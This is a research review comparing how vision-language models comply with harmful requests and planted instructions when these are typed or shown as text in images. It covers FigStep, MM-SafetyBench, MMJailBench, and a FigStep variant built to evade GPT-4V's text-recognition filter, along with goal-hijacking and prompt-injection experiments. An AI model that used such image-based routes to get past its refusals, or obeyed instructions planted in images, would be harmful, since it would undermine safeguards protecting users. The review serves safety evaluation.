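| Model | All 13 scenarios | Eight harmful scenarios | Five political and advice scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41 → 72 | 11 → 55 | 88 → 98 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45 → 72 | 16 → 56 | 91 → 98 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 36 → 47 | 1 → 17 | 93 → 94 |

The five political and advice scenarios inflate both rates and shrink the gap. LLaVA 7B's gap is 31 points with them included and 44 points on the eight harmful scenarios alone. The gap shrinks because about nine in ten of the models' answers to the typed questions in those five scenarios already counted as unsafe, which was common among models of the time. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) tested five early models on the same scenarios and found that, with typed text alone, each gave harmless answers less than 15% of the time on average.

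Later authors quote a rise from 5% to 77% as the benchmark's result. The figures are correct, but they cover only one scenario, illegal activity, and one model, LLaVA-1.5 7B. The 77% comes from images that combined a generated picture with text. With text alone in the image, the rate was 79%. On questions about economic harm, the same model's rate rose from 3% to 15%.

Liu and colleagues also ran the combined images on 12 models and found wide differences. They warned that some models were safe only because they misread the text or could not follow the instruction. In one case, MiniGPT-4 described the image, while IDEFICS asked for more context. MiniGPT-4's 17% on the harmful scenarios may therefore understate its vulnerability.

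### GPT-4V and its filter

Both academic studies drew their main results from open-weight models, and Liu and colleagues cautioned that their method might be less effective on proprietary ones. OpenAI had already tested screenshots of text before releasing GPT-4V. According to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), it converted known text jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) into screenshots to see whether images offered a new way around its safeguards. It also made screenshots of typed requests that the model should refuse, and reported that the launch system refused 100% of them.

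That figure measures the model together with a filter OpenAI had added, which extracts text from each image with a text-recognition tool and scores it for harmful content. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse. The card's other prominent figure, a 97.2% refusal rate for illicit advice, does not cover screenshots. It appears after a description of extra training on requests in which pictures replaced some of the harmful words.

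Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4V through the ChatGPT website in December 2023, using 50 questions and up to ten attempts at each. FigStep succeeded on 34% of the questions, compared with 18% when they were typed. GPT-4o, which they added for the published version, complied with 48% of FigStep requests and 28% of typed ones. The differences amount to eight questions for GPT-4V and ten for GPT-4o. Three in ten questions again asked for legal, financial or medical advice, which probably explains some of the compliance with both FigStep and typed requests.

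The researchers attributed FigStep's lower success on GPT-4V to the filter. A variant they designed to get past it succeeded on 70% of questions with GPT-4V, a rise of 36 points, and on 62% with GPT-4o. This suggests the filter was stopping requests the model would have answered. But the variant also changed what the model saw, so the rise doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

Gong and colleagues also built a similar filter. A text-recognition tool read the text in about 89% of the images, but Llama 2, acting as a classifier, flagged only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%. The filter was weaker at judging the text than at reading it. Part of that weakness comes from the test set, which includes questions that a filter for harmful content has little reason to flag, such as one about a headache.

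An independent test soon found a much lower figure for GPT-4V. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, collected 1,445 harmful questions from several sources, including FigStep's, and used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to judge the responses. GPT-4V complied with none of the typed questions and one of the FigStep versions (0.07%).

The five open-weight models in this test complied with 2% to 18% of typed questions and 15% to 36% of FigStep versions. Each model complied more often with the FigStep versions, by 8 to 26 points, which matches the direction of FigStep's main result. The effect was smaller than in the original study, however. LLaVA-1.5 7B complied with 26% of FigStep requests, compared with 84% in the original, and CogVLM with 16%, compared with 87%. The two studies used different questions and judges, and the original counted a request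 as a success if any of five attempts succeeded. An automatic judge can miss many harmful answers, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate.

OpenAI reported 100% refusal, Gong and colleagues 34% compliance, and Chen and colleagues 0.07% compliance. All three figures can be accurate because each is based on different requests and a different way of counting. They don't establish a stable rate for GPT-4V, but they show that it resisted FigStep much better than the open-weight models in the same studies. The figures cover only harmful requests, not hijacked instructions, where text planted in an image redirects the model from the user's task.

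### Which conclusions travelled too far

The safest conclusion from this period is that refusal training on typed text did not reliably protect these open-weight models when harmful words appeared in images. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) found that adding vision had damaged some models' refusals even for typed text. On one set of harmful instructions, Llama 2 Chat always refused, while MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model built on it, failed to refuse 19%. On another set of unsafe prompts, Vicuna 7B failed to refuse 9.5%, while LLaVA-1.5 7B, which was built on it, failed to refuse 26.5%. These rates come from searching for refusal phrases, so they may overstate how often the models helped.

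Removing harmful examples from LLaVA's training data only partly repaired the damage. Training on a small safety dataset of 2,000 images worked much better, often bringing the success rates of several attacks close to zero. The high rates of 2023 therefore reflect a gap in safety training that developers could reduce with little data, and they are a poor guide to models whose developers have since filled it.

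Even for these models, it is much less certain that the words escaped refusal because they were in an image. Neither study included a blank-image control. In Zhang and colleagues' later test, a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's compliance by 39 points, more than FigStep's 27-point gap on that model. The requests and scoring differed, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other, but simply adding an image could account for much of the gap. Liu and colleagues' results are evidence against this. When they paired harmful questions with unrelated photographs, LLaVA-1.5 complied with only 5% of the questions about illegal activity and 2% of those involving hate speech, close to its rates without an image.

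Gong and colleagues argued that safety training had not extended to visual input. To support this, they compared how the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 internally represented harmful and harmless questions. The two groups were clearly separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were shown as FigStep images. This fits the model's behaviour, although the comparison used a two-dimensional map, which can hide differences that remain in the full data.

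LLaVA-1.5 7B could evidently refuse many of these requests when prompted to be careful. In MM-SafetyBench's tests, adding a safety prompt cut its average compliance with the combined images from 72% to 17%, and from 56% to 5% on the eight harmful scenarios. In FigStep's tests, by contrast, an instruction to check the image for harmful text left LLaVA 13B's compliance at 92% and lowered MiniGPT-4's only from 90% to 80%. MM-SafetyBench leaves part of each request in the typed message, which may have made the harm easier to recognise.

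The claim that more capable models are more vulnerable had the weakest support. Liu and colleagues based it on two versions of LLaVA, one built on Vicuna (7 billion parameters) and one on Phi-2 (2.7 billion). On a reduced set of questions with combined images, the larger version complied with 77% and the smaller with 67%. But Vicuna and Phi-2 differed in developer and training as well as size. LLaVA's 7B and 13B versions, which share a model family, had nearly the same average rate for text in images, 71.5% and 72.2%. Neither study measured how accurately each model read the images, apart from noting misreadings in the answers, so neither could test whether reading skill affected compliance.

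## Controlled comparisons of the same request as text and as an image

FigStep and MM-SafetyBench changed the wording of a request when they moved it into an image. Several later studies kept the request the same, or nearly the same, and changed only whether the model received it as text or as an image. Their results differ on which form is riskier. In MMJailBench, the largest of these studies, models complied with typed requests about 10 percentage points more often than with images of the same requests. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, images raised compliance by an average of 7 points.

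### MMJailBench

Wang and colleagues built MMJailBench from 272 harmful goals in nine areas, such as fraud, invasion of privacy and physical harm. They wrote each goal in six persuasive framings, such as fiction or academic analysis, and paired it with five kinds of context image, such as a workplace scene. They either typed the request or printed it in the image. Combining these options gave 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 prompts per model, and 261,120 responses across 16 models.

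The typed requests also came with a context image, and in the image version the request was printed alongside the same kind of picture. Both versions therefore included an image, whereas in the main 2023 tests only the image version did.

GPT-5 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as compliance. An answer had to give actionable help to score 4.

| | Typed | Image | Image minus typed |
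|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading rate | 0.37% | 4.14% | +3.77 points |
| Compliance rate | 50.70% | 40.59% | −10.11 points |
| Conditional compliance rate | 50.89% | 42.34% | −8.55 points |

The conditional rate for images is 40.59% ÷ (1 − 0.0414) = 42.34%. Leaving out the misread requests narrows the gap from 10.11 to 8.55 points, so misreading explains about 1.6 points, or 15% of the gap. The rest comes from requests that the models seem to have understood. But misreading may explain more, because a judge that sees only the answers can miss a misreading when the model refuses.

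Compliance was higher for typed requests than for the same requests shown as images in all 18 of the benchmark's harm scenarios. The gap ranged from 5.8 points for medical and legal advice to 12.5 points for disinformation.

### Three models account for most of the difference

The gap between typed and pictured requests varies much more between models than between types of harm. Wang and colleagues give the size of the gap for each model, but not its direction.

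| Difference | Models (difference in points) | Higher compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 points | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (50.5), Kimi K2.5 (34.6), Gemini 3 Flash (34.3) | Typed |
| 10 to 20 points | Ministral 3 8B (19.9), Qwen3-VL-8B (14.4), Gemma 3 12B (13.6), Step3-VL-10B (10.5) | Unknown |
| 4 to 10 points | Qwen3-VL-Plus (9.7), GLM-4.1V-9B (8.3), InternVL3-8B (4.6), Grok 4 Fast (4.1) | Unknown |
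| Under 4 points | GPT-5 (3.6), GLM-4.6V (1.5), Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite (1.3), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.8), Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.8) | Unknown |

The three models with the largest differences, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, must all have complied more with typed requests. The 16 differences add up to 212.5 points if their direction is ignored. The average gap is 10.11 points in favour of typed text, so they add up to 16 × 10.11 = 161.8 points once direction is counted. The models that complied more with images therefore account for (212.5 − 161.8) ÷ 2, or about 25 points in total. Each of the three largest differences exceeds that total, so none of them can be in favour of images. No other model's difference reaches 25 points, so at least two models complied more with images.

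The three models account for 119 of the 162 points. For the other 13 models, compliance is on average about 3 points higher with typed text than with images. MMJailBench therefore gives good evidence that images do not raise compliance in general, but weaker evidence that they usually lower it.

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 complied with about 67% of typed requests and 16% of requests shown as images. The rates were 53% and 19% for Kimi K2.5, and 47% and 13% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are inferred from each model's overall average, which is midway between its two rates because each model received equal numbers of typed and image requests.

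Misreading could matter much more for one of these models than it does on average. Each model gave 8,160 of the 130,560 responses to images, and the 4.14% misreading rate amounts to about 5,400 responses across all models. If every misreading came from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, it would have misread two-thirds of its images and complied with 48% of the rest. Its gap on the images it read correctly would then be about 19 points instead of 50. That is an extreme case, but without misreading rates for each model, the 50-point gap is poor evidence of how well LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 refuses requests it can read.

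A model can have a small difference in compliance between text and images whether it refuses most requests or complies with many. The difference was 0.8 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Claude rarely complied with either form, while Qwen complied with about 61% of requests in each.

These results fit neither hypothesis about reading well. Contrary to the delivery hypothesis, the models apparently understood about 96% of the images, yet they complied with them less often than with typed requests. The equivalence hypothesis fits the models with small differences, but it does not explain why Gemini 3 Flash complied with more than three times as many typed requests as image requests. By December 2026, several of the models had newer versions, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

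### Plain requests moved into an image

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* is mainly a study of harmless facts. It tests whether models' answers follow a passage that contradicts what they would otherwise say, and whether this changes when the passage is shown as an image instead of typed. One experiment makes the same comparison between text and image using harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, in their plain wording, on three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-38B and LLaVA-1.6 34B.

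The experiment measures how compliance changes when the whole instruction is moved into an image from each of four starting versions of a request: typed text alone, and MM-SafetyBench's three versions with an image of the key phrase. Compliance rose in 126 of 156 comparisons, by an average of 6.99 points. The average rise was 3.74 points for Qwen, 7.93 for InternVL and 9.30 for LLaVA.

Those averages combine two kinds of comparison. Only the comparison with typed text alone measures the image-text gap, which averaged 11.6 points. Compliance rose by about 5.5 points on average compared with the three versions that already had an image. The table gives compliance rates in per cent for typed text alone and for the whole instruction in an image, as simple averages over the benchmark's scenarios.

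| Model | All 13 scenarios | Eight harmful scenarios | Five political and advice scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50 → 59 | 27 → 36 | 88 → 95 |
| InternVL3-38B | 37 → 49 | 19 → 25 | 65 → 87 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 58 → 72 | 46 → 56 | 77 → 98 |

The average gap is 8 points on the eight clearly harmful scenarios and 17 points on the questions about politics and legal, financial or health advice. Those questions therefore inflate the overall gap here, whereas they shrank it in the original MM-SafetyBench tests.

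Moving illegal-activity requests from text into images barely changed compliance on two of the three models. Compliance went from 0% to 1% on Qwen and stayed at 0% on InternVL, but rose from 4% to 10% on LLaVA. MM-SafetyBench's best-known result, the earlier jump from 5% to 77% in this scenario, came from a different model and kind of image, so it is a poor guide to how these three models respond to a plain request shown as an image.

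Poor reading probably does not explain the rise. In a separate check, smaller models from the same three families transcribed images of harmless passages almost perfectly, with similarity scores of 98 to 100 out of 100. The larger models probably read at least as well.

A model's trust in claims shown as images also seems to be separate from its readiness to comply with harmful requests shown that way. LLaVA-1.6 34B accepted surprising facts 9 to 10 points less often from images than from typed text, yet it had the largest rise in harmful compliance. Qwen accepted them 4 to 7 points more often from images and had the smallest rise. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one general preference for images or text explains both behaviours.

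### Moving only the harmful words

Two other studies keep most of the request as text and put only its harmful words in the image. These comparisons are less direct because the model has to combine the two parts, but both studies try to account for whether it succeeded.

*Text2VLM* automatically converts typed test sets into prompts that combine text with an image. A language model first summarises any prompt longer than 200 characters, and a second model picks out the phrases that make the prompt harmful. These phrases go into an image as a list, and markers in the typed text show where each belongs. The study applied this method to four harmful test sets, covering cyberattacks, misuse of tools that run code, hate speech and medical harm, and to one set of harmless tasks, MT-Bench. It tested LLaVA-1.6 with 7 and 34 billion parameters and VILA-1.5 with 8 and 40 billion.

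On the harmless tasks, all four models understood nearly every typed prompt but noticeably fewer when the prompts were converted to images. VILA-1.5 8B had the most trouble. On the harmful sets, refusals fell most for medical requests, which the models had usually refused when typed. Refusals fell less for cyberattack and hate speech requests, few of which the models had refused when typed.

The study limits its conclusion to prompts that the models understood, but it counts every refusal as understanding. A model that refuses an unreadable image therefore raises the measured refusal rate. This error makes the observed fall in refusals look smaller, so the fall is more convincing. However, the study doesn't show whether refusals fell because the harmful words were in an image or because they were scattered among markers.

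Human reviewers checked 80 conversions, 20 from each harmful set. They rated 73 of the summaries good or great and judged all the extracted phrases appropriate in 75 cases. But in 20 cases the process missed at least one harmful phrase, which stayed in the typed text. Summarising is also a problem because the converted prompts can differ from the originals in wording as well as form.

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) checked comprehension more carefully in *Omni-SafetyBench*. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 parallel versions, using text, images, video and audio, and tested 11 models that accept all of these. For each version, they also asked the model a harmless question about what it perceived. Five judge models compared the answer with the original request and decided by majority vote whether the model had understood. In a sample of 500 responses, these decisions agreed with those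 of human annotators 94% of the time.

A separate comprehension test shows whether a model misread a request, even when it refused. Pan and colleagues report separate results for typed text and text printed in an image for one model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, which they also retrained on four safety datasets. The table gives conditional compliance rates.

| Added safety training | Typed | Key phrase in an image | Gap |
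|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | +47 points |
| HH-Harmless, text only | 5.7% | 40.5% | +35 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, text only | 7.8% | 50.4% | +43 points |
| VLGuard, images and text | 5.6% | 13.6% | +8 points |
| SPA-VL, images and text | 5.7% | 15.6% | +10 points |

Before the added training, MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused 67% of the requests it understood when they were typed and 28% when the key phrase was in an image, as the delivery hypothesis predicts.

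Text-only safety training helped with both forms but left a gap of at least 35 points between them. Training with images closed most of that gap. The model's score on a general test fell by only 1 to 2 points after training with images, so it had not simply lost the ability to answer. Safety training with images can therefore matter far more than reading skill. The experiment tested only one model, using requests split between image and text, and the gap might be smaller if the whole request were in the image.

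### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in their models, wording, attached images and scoring, and any of these could reverse the result. Two further comparisons help to separate these factors. Li and colleagues tested plain requests on ten newer models, and eight refused images of text less often than typed requests, though the average refusal rate fell only from 93% to 88%. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) used prompts already reworked to get past refusals, and none of its four models complied more with images than with typed text.

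| Study | Wording | Part shown in the image | Image attached to typed version | Result for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Persuasive framings | Whole request | Yes | Compliance 10 points lower |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Reworked to get past refusals | Whole request | No | Compliance equal or lower on all four models |
| *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* | Plain | Whole request | No | Compliance 12 points higher |
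| Li and colleagues | Plain | Whole request | No | Refusals 5 points lower |
| Pan and colleagues | Plain | Key phrase | No | Compliance 47 points higher on one model |
| *Text2VLM* | Existing test sets, long prompts summarised | Key phrases | No | Fewer refusals |

Model generation explains some of the difference in the size of the gaps, but not their direction as well. LLaVA-1.6 is older than most of the models in MMJailBench, and the retraining of MiniCPM-o 2.6 shows how much safety data with images can change. But MMJailBench also includes smaller models from the same Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 series that *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* tested. Their gaps in MMJailBench were at most 1 and 5 points in either direction, compared with rises of 8 and 12 points for the larger versions. Model size could contribute to this difference, but the generation is the same. The ten models that Li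 and colleagues tested are also recent, and most of them still refused images less often.

Which format gets more compliance lines up more closely with how the requests are worded. Images usually got more compliance than typed text when the prompts were plain, but typed text got at least as much when they were reworked. This may be because framings developed for typed text work less well in images. Framing also has a large effect of its own. In MMJailBench, average compliance ranged from 23% to 64% depending on the framing, while typed and pictured requests differed by only 10 points. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that stories shown as comics kept much of their effect when given as text.

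Gemini 3 Flash appears in both MMJailBench and Omni-SafetyBench, which allows a rough check. With MMJailBench's framings and context images, it complied with about 47% of typed requests and 13% of pictured ones. With Omni-SafetyBench's plain requests, its conditional rate averaged 4% over four versions that used text, images, video or audio alone. If the four count equally, its typed rate there was at most 16%, so the typed rate in MMJailBench was at least about three times as high. The rate for pictured requests shows no similar rise, since Omni-SafetyBench's average was 21% when typed text accompanied another medium. This comparison is only suggestive, because the requests and judges differed and the 21% includes generated pictures, video and sound.

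FigStep's small experiment is an exception. LLaVA-1.5 13B complied less often with plain questions in images than with typed ones, and only the FigStep wording reversed this. That wording was designed for images, whereas most of the framings in later studies were developed with text. The effect of a wording seems to depend on whether it suits text or images. A firm test would give the same models plain and framed versions of the same requests, both typed and as images. MMJailBench has no plain version, and its published framing results combine typed and pictured requests.

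The 12-point rise in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* includes any effect of adding an image, because the typed baseline had none. The blank-image tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that this effect can be large and can raise or lower compliance, but *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) found that compliance stayed low when a harmless image accompanied a typed request. The smaller rise of 5.5 points over versions that already had an image suggests that the attachment might explain about half of the total. This estimate is uncertain because those images already contained or depicted the key phrase.

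In MMJailBench, typed and pictured requests both came with a context image, but the image may have affected them unequally. Context images raised compliance by about 10 points on average across both forms. If they raised it by 15 points for typed requests and 5 for pictured ones, that alone would produce the 10-point gap between the two. A scene may influence a model less when the model also has to read a long instruction in the same image. However, context images cannot be the general explanation, because Balakrishnan and colleagues found no advantage for images even though their typed prompts had no attachment.

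The judge's threshold is harder to assess. MMJailBench gives general or partial harmful information a score of 3, which does not count as compliance. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* counts an answer as compliance if the model produces harmful content instead of refusing, which sounds less strict. For example, a model might refuse 50 of 100 typed requests, help partly with 5 and help fully with 45. When the same requests are shown as images, it might refuse 40, help partly with 25 and help fully with 35. Compliance would then be 10 points lower for images if only full help counts, but 10 points higher if any help counts.

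Such a pattern is plausible because Sun and colleagues saw shorter answers when harmless problems were shown as images. GPT-5's success rate in MMJailBench was only 0.3 points above that of human experts, which shows that they applied the same threshold, but a lower threshold could still give a different gap. Reporting the full distribution of scores for text and for images would show whether the gap depends on the threshold.

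### Weaker refusals and weaker instruction-following

A single mechanism could produce both results. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, suggest that models are worse both at refusing harmful content in images and at following instructions in them. They studied prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document or web page to redirect a model from the user's task. Prompt injection differs from a user making a harmful request, but their study gives direct evidence about whether models obey text in images.

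In a harmless version of the test, the researchers gave six models two conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. The models followed the typed instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the image. In the researchers' prompt injection tests on ten models, hidden instructions also worked less often when the untrusted document was in an image, wherever they had worked at all as text. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) reports a similar drop on all six of its models for two types of planted instruction. For a third type, which tells the model to replace its answer with a fixed phrase, a Qwen model still obeyed the instruction in most of the images.

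The effect of moving a harmful request into an image depends on how often the model would refuse the typed version. As before, F is the share of requests that a model refuses after reading them, and Q is the share of unrefused answers that actually help. Suppose a hypothetical model can read every request, and moving a request into an image lowers F by 10 points and Q from 0.9 to 0.6.

| Request | Typed compliance | Image compliance | Gap |
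|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, F falls from 0.95 to 0.85 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% | 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% | +4.5 points |
| Framed, F falls from 0.40 to 0.30 | 0.60 × 0.9 = 54% | 0.70 × 0.6 = 42% | −12 points |

The model refuses less often in both cases. It had refused almost all plain requests, so the extra answers outweigh the loss of quality. The loss of quality matters more for framed requests because the model was already answering most of them. This would explain why plain requests tend to give positive gaps and framed ones negative gaps, even on the same model.

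The evidence for the second half of this mechanism is incomplete. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues gave models a single instruction, the models followed it almost every time, whether it was typed or shown in an image. The models favored typed text when a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image. A harmful request shown as an image normally comes with a typed instruction to respond to it, so the two don't conflict. Models may still follow instructions less reliably when a request is long and complicated, as the framed ones are, but the test used simple instructions and so couldn't detect this.

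## Do models that read better comply more? Correlations across models

If poor reading is what keeps models from acting on harmful requests in images, compliance rates should be higher among models with better reading scores. A 2024 study found a strong correlation between reading and a related behaviour, but it covered only five models and no harmful requests. Later studies found both high and low compliance rates among models that read well.

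### How researchers score reading

Reading benchmarks test whether a model can answer questions that require reading text in an image. TextVQA uses photographs of everyday scenes, such as shop signs and labelled bottles. OCR-VQA uses book covers, with questions about details such as the title or author. *OCRBench* (2023) contains 1,000 manually checked questions on several tasks, including recognising words and extracting particular entries from documents. *OCRBench v2* (2025) has 10,000 questions covering 23 tasks, and a private set of 1,500 images that developers cannot train on.

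These scores are only a rough guide to how many harmful requests a model can read. Many benchmark answers are short, such as a name or a price, while a request is at least a full sentence. If a model recognises each word with probability p and its errors are independent, it reads a 20-word request perfectly with probability p²⁰, which is 12% for p = 0.90, 36% for p = 0.95 and 82% for p = 0.99. Small differences between high scores could therefore matter, although a model can often understand a sentence despite misreading a word. *OCRBench v2* also tests locating text and reasoning about it, so a model can lose points on images it reads perfectly.

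Clear printed text is now easy for most models. Tests of harmful requests mostly use plain lettering, and the 16 models in MMJailBench misread only about 4% of its images on average. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent proprietary models on harder images with two overlapping texts, one formed by contours and the other by shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, most models read the contour text about as accurately as people did, but they almost never read all of the shaded text. At 64 by 64 pixels, neither people nor models could read the contour text, but the models read the shaded text well.

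### Reading text and using it

Qwen3-VL-8B's results on school maths problems showed that a model can transcribe an image well and still use the text less well than typed text. Sun and colleagues also compared the word error rate of models' transcriptions with their accuracy on the same material as images. The correlation across all models and tasks was 0.238. If misreading were the main problem, the correlation should be strongly negative, because more errors would mean fewer correct answers. But the calculation combines tasks of very different difficulty, which could hide a stronger relationship within each task. Sun and colleagues suggest that errors in a few critical symbols, such as the operators in a sum, may matter more than the total number of errors.

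The effect of showing text as an image also depends on the material. GPT-5.2 solved 96% of the maths problems when they were typed and 97% when everything was in an image. With images, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 72% on questions about Wikipedia passages but rose from 52% to 77% on questions about scientific papers. Changing only the font shifted some models' accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and handwriting caused the largest losses. A single reading score therefore can't predict how a model will handle every image of text, even when the task is harmless.

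### A correlation of 0.861 from five models

The most direct evidence for a link with reading skill comes from Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*. They typed a question about a photograph and added an instruction to the image to do a different task instead. An attack counted as successful only if the model did only the new task and answered it correctly. Each model received 500 cases, and GPT-4 and GPT-4V judged the answers. The table gives the results as percentages.

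| Model | Switched to the new task | Correct when it switched | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 17.0 | 92.9 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 9.4 | 70.2 | 6.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 4.4 | 40.9 | 1.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.4 | 41.2 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.8 | 75.0 | 0.6 |

The researchers measured reading with 500 OCR-VQA questions that required recognising 100 to 150 characters, close to the average of 134 in their attack images. The correlation between reading accuracy and attack success was 0.861.

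With only five models, this figure is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r from n models is to convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 1.297 and the standard error is 0.707, so the interval for z runs from −0.089 to 2.683. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.99. The true relationship could be almost perfect or absent. The same correlation from 20 models would give an interval of 0.68 to 0.94.

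The five models also fall into two groups. GPT-4V and Gemini were leading proprietary models that read well, while the other three were open-weight research models that read less well. Any other difference between the groups, such as better training in following instructions, could produce a similar correlation.

The definition of success also strengthens the relationship. GPT-4V switched tasks about four times as often as InstructBLIP, but its success rate was nine times as high, because InstructBLIP got most of the new tasks wrong. The success rate therefore partly measures how well a model answers questions about photographs. The judges' decisions about which task a model had done matched a human reviewer's in 88% of the answers checked, so differences of a percentage point or two between the weaker models mean little.

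Other results from the same study suggest that compliance depended on more than reading skill. Models switched tasks more often when the new instruction was typed than when it was shown in an image. This gap was especially large for GPT-4V, even though it read the images accurately. Kimura and colleagues also told GPT-4V in its system prompt to ignore instructions in images. The attack's success rate fell from 15.8% to 1.8%, although the prompt did not make the text harder to read.

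The hijacked tasks were ordinary questions about photographs, so the models had no reason to refuse them. The experiment therefore tests two of the three steps to a helpful answer, reading and answering, but not refusal. It supports the delivery hypothesis's premise that a model must read an instruction before acting on it. But a model that follows harmless instructions in images might still refuse harmful ones.

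### Small models that read instructions but do not follow them

A larger comparison from March 2025 found several models that read planted instructions well but rarely followed them. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* added text to photographs, telling the model to answer a question with a specific word. The table shows how often 12 open-weight models did so when the word was "sorry".

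| Model family | Success rate, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7B: 0%; 13B: 0%; 34B: 0%; 72B: 69% |
| InternVL2.5 | 8B: 0.1%; 38B: 26%; 78B: 2% |
| Ovis2 | 8B: 9%; 16B: 39%; 34B: 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B: 0.3%; 72B: 90% |

In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to output only the instruction in the image and counted exact copies. Smaller models often passed this test even though they rarely followed the instruction. In two of the families, the attack's success rate rose with size and then fell, so larger models were not always more vulnerable.

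An attack counted as successful only if the answer was exactly the requested word. A model that put the word in a sentence or added an explanation counted as resisting. This rule may make some small models look more resistant than they were, because they may lack the skill to follow an unusual format exactly.

The choice of word mattered greatly for the two proprietary models. GPT-4o gave the requested answer 60% of the time for "sorry" and 77% for "unknown", but only 0.5% for "suicide". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 67%, 58% and 1.5%. Legibility probably doesn't explain these differences, since only one printed word changed. They suggest that the models responded to the meaning of the text, which a model must also do to refuse a harmful request. However, producing an upsetting word is not the same as giving harmful help, so these rates don't measure compliance with harmful requests.

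### Larger models that read better but are less misled

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) found a case in which models that read better were less affected by text in images. The researchers photographed objects beside handwritten notes with unrelated words on them, such as a clock beside a note with the word "taxi". The models then chose whether the image showed the object or the thing named on the note. The dataset has 1,162 photographs, plus copies with the writing covered.

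With the writing covered, every vision-language model tested chose the right object at least 97% of the time. With the writing visible, accuracy was 58% for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6 and 85% for the 34-billion version. For the Gemma 3 versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, it was 58%, 52% and 82%. In both families, accuracy improved only between the middle and largest sizes.

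The LLaVA comparison is useful because all its versions use the same image encoder. On its own, that encoder identified the right object in only 34% of the photographs with notes. The larger language model seems to use the same visual information better. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that larger language models improved scores on text-recognition benchmarks, so better reading accompanied greater resistance to misleading words.

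However, the words in SCAM were false labels, not instructions. Good reading can help a model recognise that a word is only a label on a note and disregard it. In a harmful request, the words are an instruction, and the model has to decide whether to follow it. A model can handle false labels well and still follow instructions it should ignore. GPT-4o was the least misled model in SCAM, with 97% accuracy, but in the March 2025 study it often obeyed instructions to answer "sorry" or "unknown".

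### Four models on FigStep

*Seeing the Threat* addresses the question most directly of these studies because it tested harmful requests. Ren and colleagues claim that built-in text recognition strengthens resistance. They based this claim on a transcription test, which Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL 2.5 passed and LLaVA-1.5 failed. They then measured how four models answered FigStep requests. The results are shown below in per cent.

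| Model | Full answer (non-refusal) | Partial answer | Refusal | Did not follow the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60 | 22 | 18 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 22 | 24 | 52 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 4 | 2 | 10 | 84 |

The two good readers differ by 38 points, and the supposed non-reader falls between them. With partial answers included, the rates are 82% for Qwen, 78% for LLaVA and 46% for InternVL. The paper's conclusion that models with built-in text recognition "remain susceptible" also weakens the claim.

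All the FigStep percentages are even numbers, which suggests a sample of 50 questions. If so, the 12-point gap between Qwen and LLaVA is only six questions and could easily be chance. The 38-point gap between Qwen and InternVL would be 19 questions, which is much harder to explain by chance.

LLaVA could probably also read the requests. It failed to follow only 2% of them, and in one published example it responded to a request to draft a legal contract by saying that the image presented three methods for doing so. In FigStep's original tests, a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 answered most of the requests. A model may fail to transcribe an image when asked directly but still take in enough of the text to answer the request.

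Llama's low compliance rate is also poor evidence about reading. Ren and colleagues attribute many of its failures to the model mistaking requests for attempts to identify someone. In a correlation across models, Llama would count as resistant, although it often seems to have misunderstood what the user wanted.

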